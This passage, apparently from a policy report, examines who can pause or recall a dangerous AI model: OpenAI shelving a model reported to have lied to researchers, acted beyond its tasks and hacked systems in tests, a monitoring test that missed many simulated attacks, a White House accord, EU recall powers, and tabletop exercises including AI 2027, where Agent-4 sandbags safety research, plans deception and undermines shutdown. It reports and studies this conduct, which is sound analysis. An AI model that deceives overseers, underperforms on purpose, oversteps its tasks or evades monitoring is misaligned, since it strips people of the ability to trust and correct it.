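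OpenAI also isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta had also found their models hacking real systems during tests, so OpenAI was not alone in needing such rules.

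A rule that requires pausing a model works only if monitoring detects the behavior that should trigger the pause. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. The system missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. A powerful model can also be hard to stop because it runs across many machines. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the passwords and permissions an AI agent needs, which may stop the agent from doing harm even if it is still running.

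OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

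OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to launch in October, while its competitors were releasing new models. That is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. But the decision was about as easy as such decisions get, because no customer relied on GPT-6.1 Astra yet and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks. OpenAI was also under pressure after the July break-in. DiMolfetta (2026) had reported a further disclosure in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* three days before the announcement.

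OpenAI set its own safety standard and decided whether GPT-6.1 Astra met it, so a company with a lower standard could have released a similar model.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

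The companies agreed that independent auditors would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and promised to try to prevent their models from hacking other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

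*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor who finds a dangerous model can tell the company and its board, but has no legal power under the accord to make them withdraw it. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

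The accord could still make a shutdown more likely. A written warning from an auditor would make it harder for executives to claim later that they had not known of a danger, and board members might insist on acting. Much will depend on whether the companies' internal controls define when they must stop a model.

### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task), withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also evaluate a model, question its developer and, if it finds serious and well-supported grounds for concern about a large-scale risk, require the developer to reduce that risk. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's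 enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the American order against Fable 5.

The European procedure addresses several of Krikorian's objections. The law states the grounds for action, and the EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer, and it can make the developer's own promises binding instead of ordering a recall. This procedure would probably take longer than one evening. The legal standard is broad, so a developer still cannot know in advance exactly which test result would lead to a recall.

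The European Commission can remove a model only from the EU market, so a developer could keep offering it elsewhere. The EU's AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own security. If an army and the public use the same model, the Commission can have it withdrawn from the public while the army keeps using it.

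### Who can stop a model at each stage

| Who decides | Before release | In commercial use | In US military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can halt training or cancel the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra | Can close its own service, but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded | Can warn the Pentagon or withhold new versions; Memorandum 11 aims to remove any power to disable the model |
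| US Commerce Department | Has no general licensing power, but officials can ask for a limited release, as with GPT-5.6 | Can use export controls, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Has no established role |
| The president and the Pentagon | Can press a company to delay | Can stop federal agencies from using a model | Can suspend or remove it at any time |
| Auditors under the September accord | Can advise the company | Can advise the company | Have no power to stop it |
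| European Commission | Does not have to approve a release | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Has no power |

Several parties may be able to switch off a commercial model, and not all of them profit from it. In military use, only the organisation that relies on the model and the president above it clearly have the power to stop it. American nuclear weapons plants were in much the same position until a court made them obey the waste law in 1984. The developer of a military model knows it best but can only advise on whether to stop it.

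Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of Memorandum 11 into its annual defence and intelligence laws and to fund independent testing. Congress could use the same laws to require the Pentagon to answer a developer's safety warning within a fixed time and to send the warning and the answer to the committees that oversee it. Commanders would still decide whether to switch a model off, but the committees would know when they had decided not to.

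## What officials decided in exercises about dangerous AI

Few governments have had to decide whether to stop a dangerous AI model that gave them something they badly needed. As a result, much of the evidence about what officials would do comes from tabletop exercises, in which people take assigned roles and talk through an imaginary crisis without carrying out the actions they propose. The basic question, according to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), is what a team would do if a certain event happened.

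The research institute RAND ran 52 exercises on nine AI crises in about a year, according to its researcher Rich Girven. He described the aim as preparedness, not prediction. Each exercise took two hours and needed no preparation. An expert briefed the players on the crisis, and a facilitator led their discussion of options that their fictional staff had drawn up. The crisis then changed, usually for the worse.

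*Wargames as Data* (2023) argues for such methods because players in a game make human decisions and react to each other's moves. Surveys leave out the reactions, and computer models leave out the human decisions. The paper also argues that competition makes players take a game seriously, but RAND's players all advised the same government, so they had no opponent.

The players also lose nothing by choosing badly, and the scenario's author decides what has gone wrong and what the players know about it. There are also few groups. If only half of all such groups would raise a particular concern, there is still a 6 percent chance that four groups would all raise it. RAND's groups were not fully independent, because they heard nearly the same briefing. Exercises are therefore better at showing which problems experienced people notice than at predicting what a president would do.

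### A cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that began in spring 2025. Participants played the principals of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president. They learned that a cyberattack on drones, robots, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they heard that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories, and they did not communicate.

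Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The results are therefore mostly evidence of what policy analysts think a government should do.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prevent Chinese moves around Taiwan. If AI agents had acted alone, they would want China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could not easily do both, so the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

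In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They preferred to switch off only the riskiest systems, but they did not know which those were or where companies had installed them, and foreign firms had made many of the machines. Some players wanted physical switches because an infected machine might not respond to a remote command. Two groups discussed how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

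The players also expected emergency measures to do serious economic and social harm, but they could not estimate how much. Their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

At least some players in every run argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI, and wanted plans to keep developing it during the crisis. This was the main strategic reason players gave for keeping AI. That argument supports keeping defensive models that officials can trust, but not leaving the hostile agents running.

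Nobody in the scenario owned the agents or gained anything from them, so the exercise did not test whether officials would give up a system they valued. The players held back because they lacked the means to act. The scenario also made a shutdown look especially hard, because the agents had already spread around the world. If it had begun while one company still ran the agents in its own data centres, the players might have found the problem much easier.

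### A government-backed model that criminals exploit

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND Europe's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had a stake in the model because it had publicly backed and funded the developer.

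Acting against the developer would have harmed a company that the government considered a strategic asset, and it would have meant admitting a failure of governance. Ministers can blame a purely private company for releasing an unsafe model, but in this scenario they had chosen the developer, paid it and presented it as a national success, so people would ask why they had not insisted on better safeguards first. The admission becomes more damaging each time the government publicly supports the developer.

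The players also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on risk assessments that the developer supplied voluntarily and had reason to make reassuring. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. A minister who wanted to protect the developer could have used either uncertainty as a reason to wait.

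Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and procurement could help governments get more information from developers. This support makes it embarrassing for a government to act against a company, but it could also make the danger easier to detect if the government sets its conditions before it pays.

In the second turn, another developer released an open-weight model with the same abilities as FlowGPT but few safeguards, which anybody could download and run. The government could still pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it could not withdraw copies of the new model that people had already downloaded. Restricting FlowGPT would now have hurt the national company while criminals moved to the new model.

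Restricting FlowGPT after the new model appeared would have had much less benefit, but restricting it earlier would still have prevented attacks in the meantime. Suppose that a restriction would stop 40 successful attacks a month until an equivalent open-weight model appeared four months later. Acting immediately would prevent 160 attacks, but spending two months deciding whether there was a crisis would reduce that to 80. Barnett warns that governments may not recognise the point after which they can no longer restrain AI, and lists the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as one event that could bring it about.

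The scenario assumes that the open-weight model is as capable as FlowGPT. If it had been a year behind, the government would have kept most of its influence. However, the players' difficulty with a model that anyone can copy does not depend on the details of the story.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise on AI-designed viruses that they ran ten times with 119 people. Some participants wanted to restrict AI models, while others wanted to focus on the people who might misuse them.

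### The committee vote in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published the fictional scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They ran tabletop exercises while preparing it but wrote the characters' decisions themselves, so the story is their argument about what officials would do.

In September 2027, an American company called OpenBrain uses 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 to do its AI research. The copies make a year's progress every week. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when the researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Tools that read its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and taking over, sometimes during unrelated work. Each finding could have an innocent explanation.

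The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to the previous model, Agent-3. After a whistleblower tells the press, the government and the company set up a joint committee to decide. Those who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's leading project is only two months behind. The United States could protect its lead during a pause by sabotaging the Chinese project or agreeing to a last-minute treaty, but to the committee both seem extreme and unlikely. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

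The story has two endings, and which one happens depends on how two committee members vote. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem, Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own goals, and humanity eventually dies out. In the second, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

Even then, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but blocks the shared memory its copies use to coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, which finally gives the company's leaders enough evidence to shut the model down. A safer replacement speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the company loses its lead. The president restores the lead by transferring computing power from five other American companies. People stay in control, but Rodriguez and Cox describe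 *AI 2027*'s alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power.

The story is most persuasive when the committee hesitates to pause without proof, which the researchers can get only after a pause has begun. A real committee could face the same problem whatever the year or the size of its lead. It would also have to consider false alarms, which the story largely avoids because readers know that Agent-4 is misaligned.

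Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the first ending because they found it most plausible. They wrote the second, in which AI development slows down, as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice but do not recommend the rest of the second ending. They compare predicting what such an AI would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

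### Criticisms and later revisions

The rivalry that drives the committee's decision may be less compelling in reality than in the story. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium is in a state's own interest if losing control of AI would do it enough harm. In Tan's model, the result is different for a state that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway. As evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, the 2026 paper cites the safety institutes they have set up and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. This evidence is weak because those governments agreed to study AI and did not give up any model.

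The second ending may also make shutdown look too easy. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and might discover the plan to separate its copies before anyone could carry it out. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, drops the assumption that the company simply shuts the model down. It also gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, so the company could lose its lead at home as well if it paused.

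In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the story. In the story, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened. One index put the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones, and the group thought the true gap might be larger.

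If the gap were still four months when a committee had to vote, the company could pause for three months and still be ahead. The group's forecasts now assume development goes as fast as technically possible, so they do not predict whether a government would intervene.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if both countries fear the same danger, they still have to settle which of them keeps the lead. Washington would probably reject a deal that let Chinese firms catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

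### Observed reasons and assumed ones

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six exercises in which China began a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Some experienced people therefore find the argument about falling behind China persuasive, but a committee's decision could depend on who sits on it.

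| Reason for not shutting AI down | Where it arose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The government lacks the means | Robot Insurgency | Players raised it in all four runs, after the author had made the attack worldwide |
| A shutdown could do great economic and social harm | Robot Insurgency | Players' judgement, without estimates |
| The country needs AI for defence | Robot Insurgency | Some players argued this in every run |
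| Acting means admitting a failure | RAND Europe | Officials discussed it in all three sessions, but the authors invented the state funding |
| Criminals can switch to an open-weight model | RAND Europe | The authors added the model, and officials responded to it |
| The evidence of danger is inconclusive | *AI 2027* | The authors' assumption |
| China is two months behind | *AI 2027* | The authors' assumption, though players in Two Moonshots reacted to a similar fear |

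This table records what people said, not what they did with a real model. The European officials would not have faced the political consequences of acting against FlowGPT's developer, yet those consequences still dominated their discussions. Real ministers might feel that pressure more strongly, although people playing ministers may also exaggerate how political a minister would be. The doubts about switching off thousands of machines depend less on imagined stakes, because they concern whether the United States has the equipment and plans to do it.

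Some events of 2026 turned out differently from the exercises. The US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in one evening, but the department that gave the order did not rely on either model. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a public release. The committee in *AI 2027* votes on internal use, which is much harder to give up because Agent-4's research keeps the company ahead.

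AI companies now run exercises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives are preparing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They expect Democrats in Congress to try to shut AI down quickly but to struggle, because the economy depends heavily on investment in AI and people have already downloaded too many open-weight models. The European officials also faced the problem of downloaded models, but the companies' agreement is weak evidence that it would make a shutdown difficult, since they would lose the most from one. Much of the companies' planning consists of trying to educate members of Congress, who may therefore first hear from them that a shutdown is impractical.
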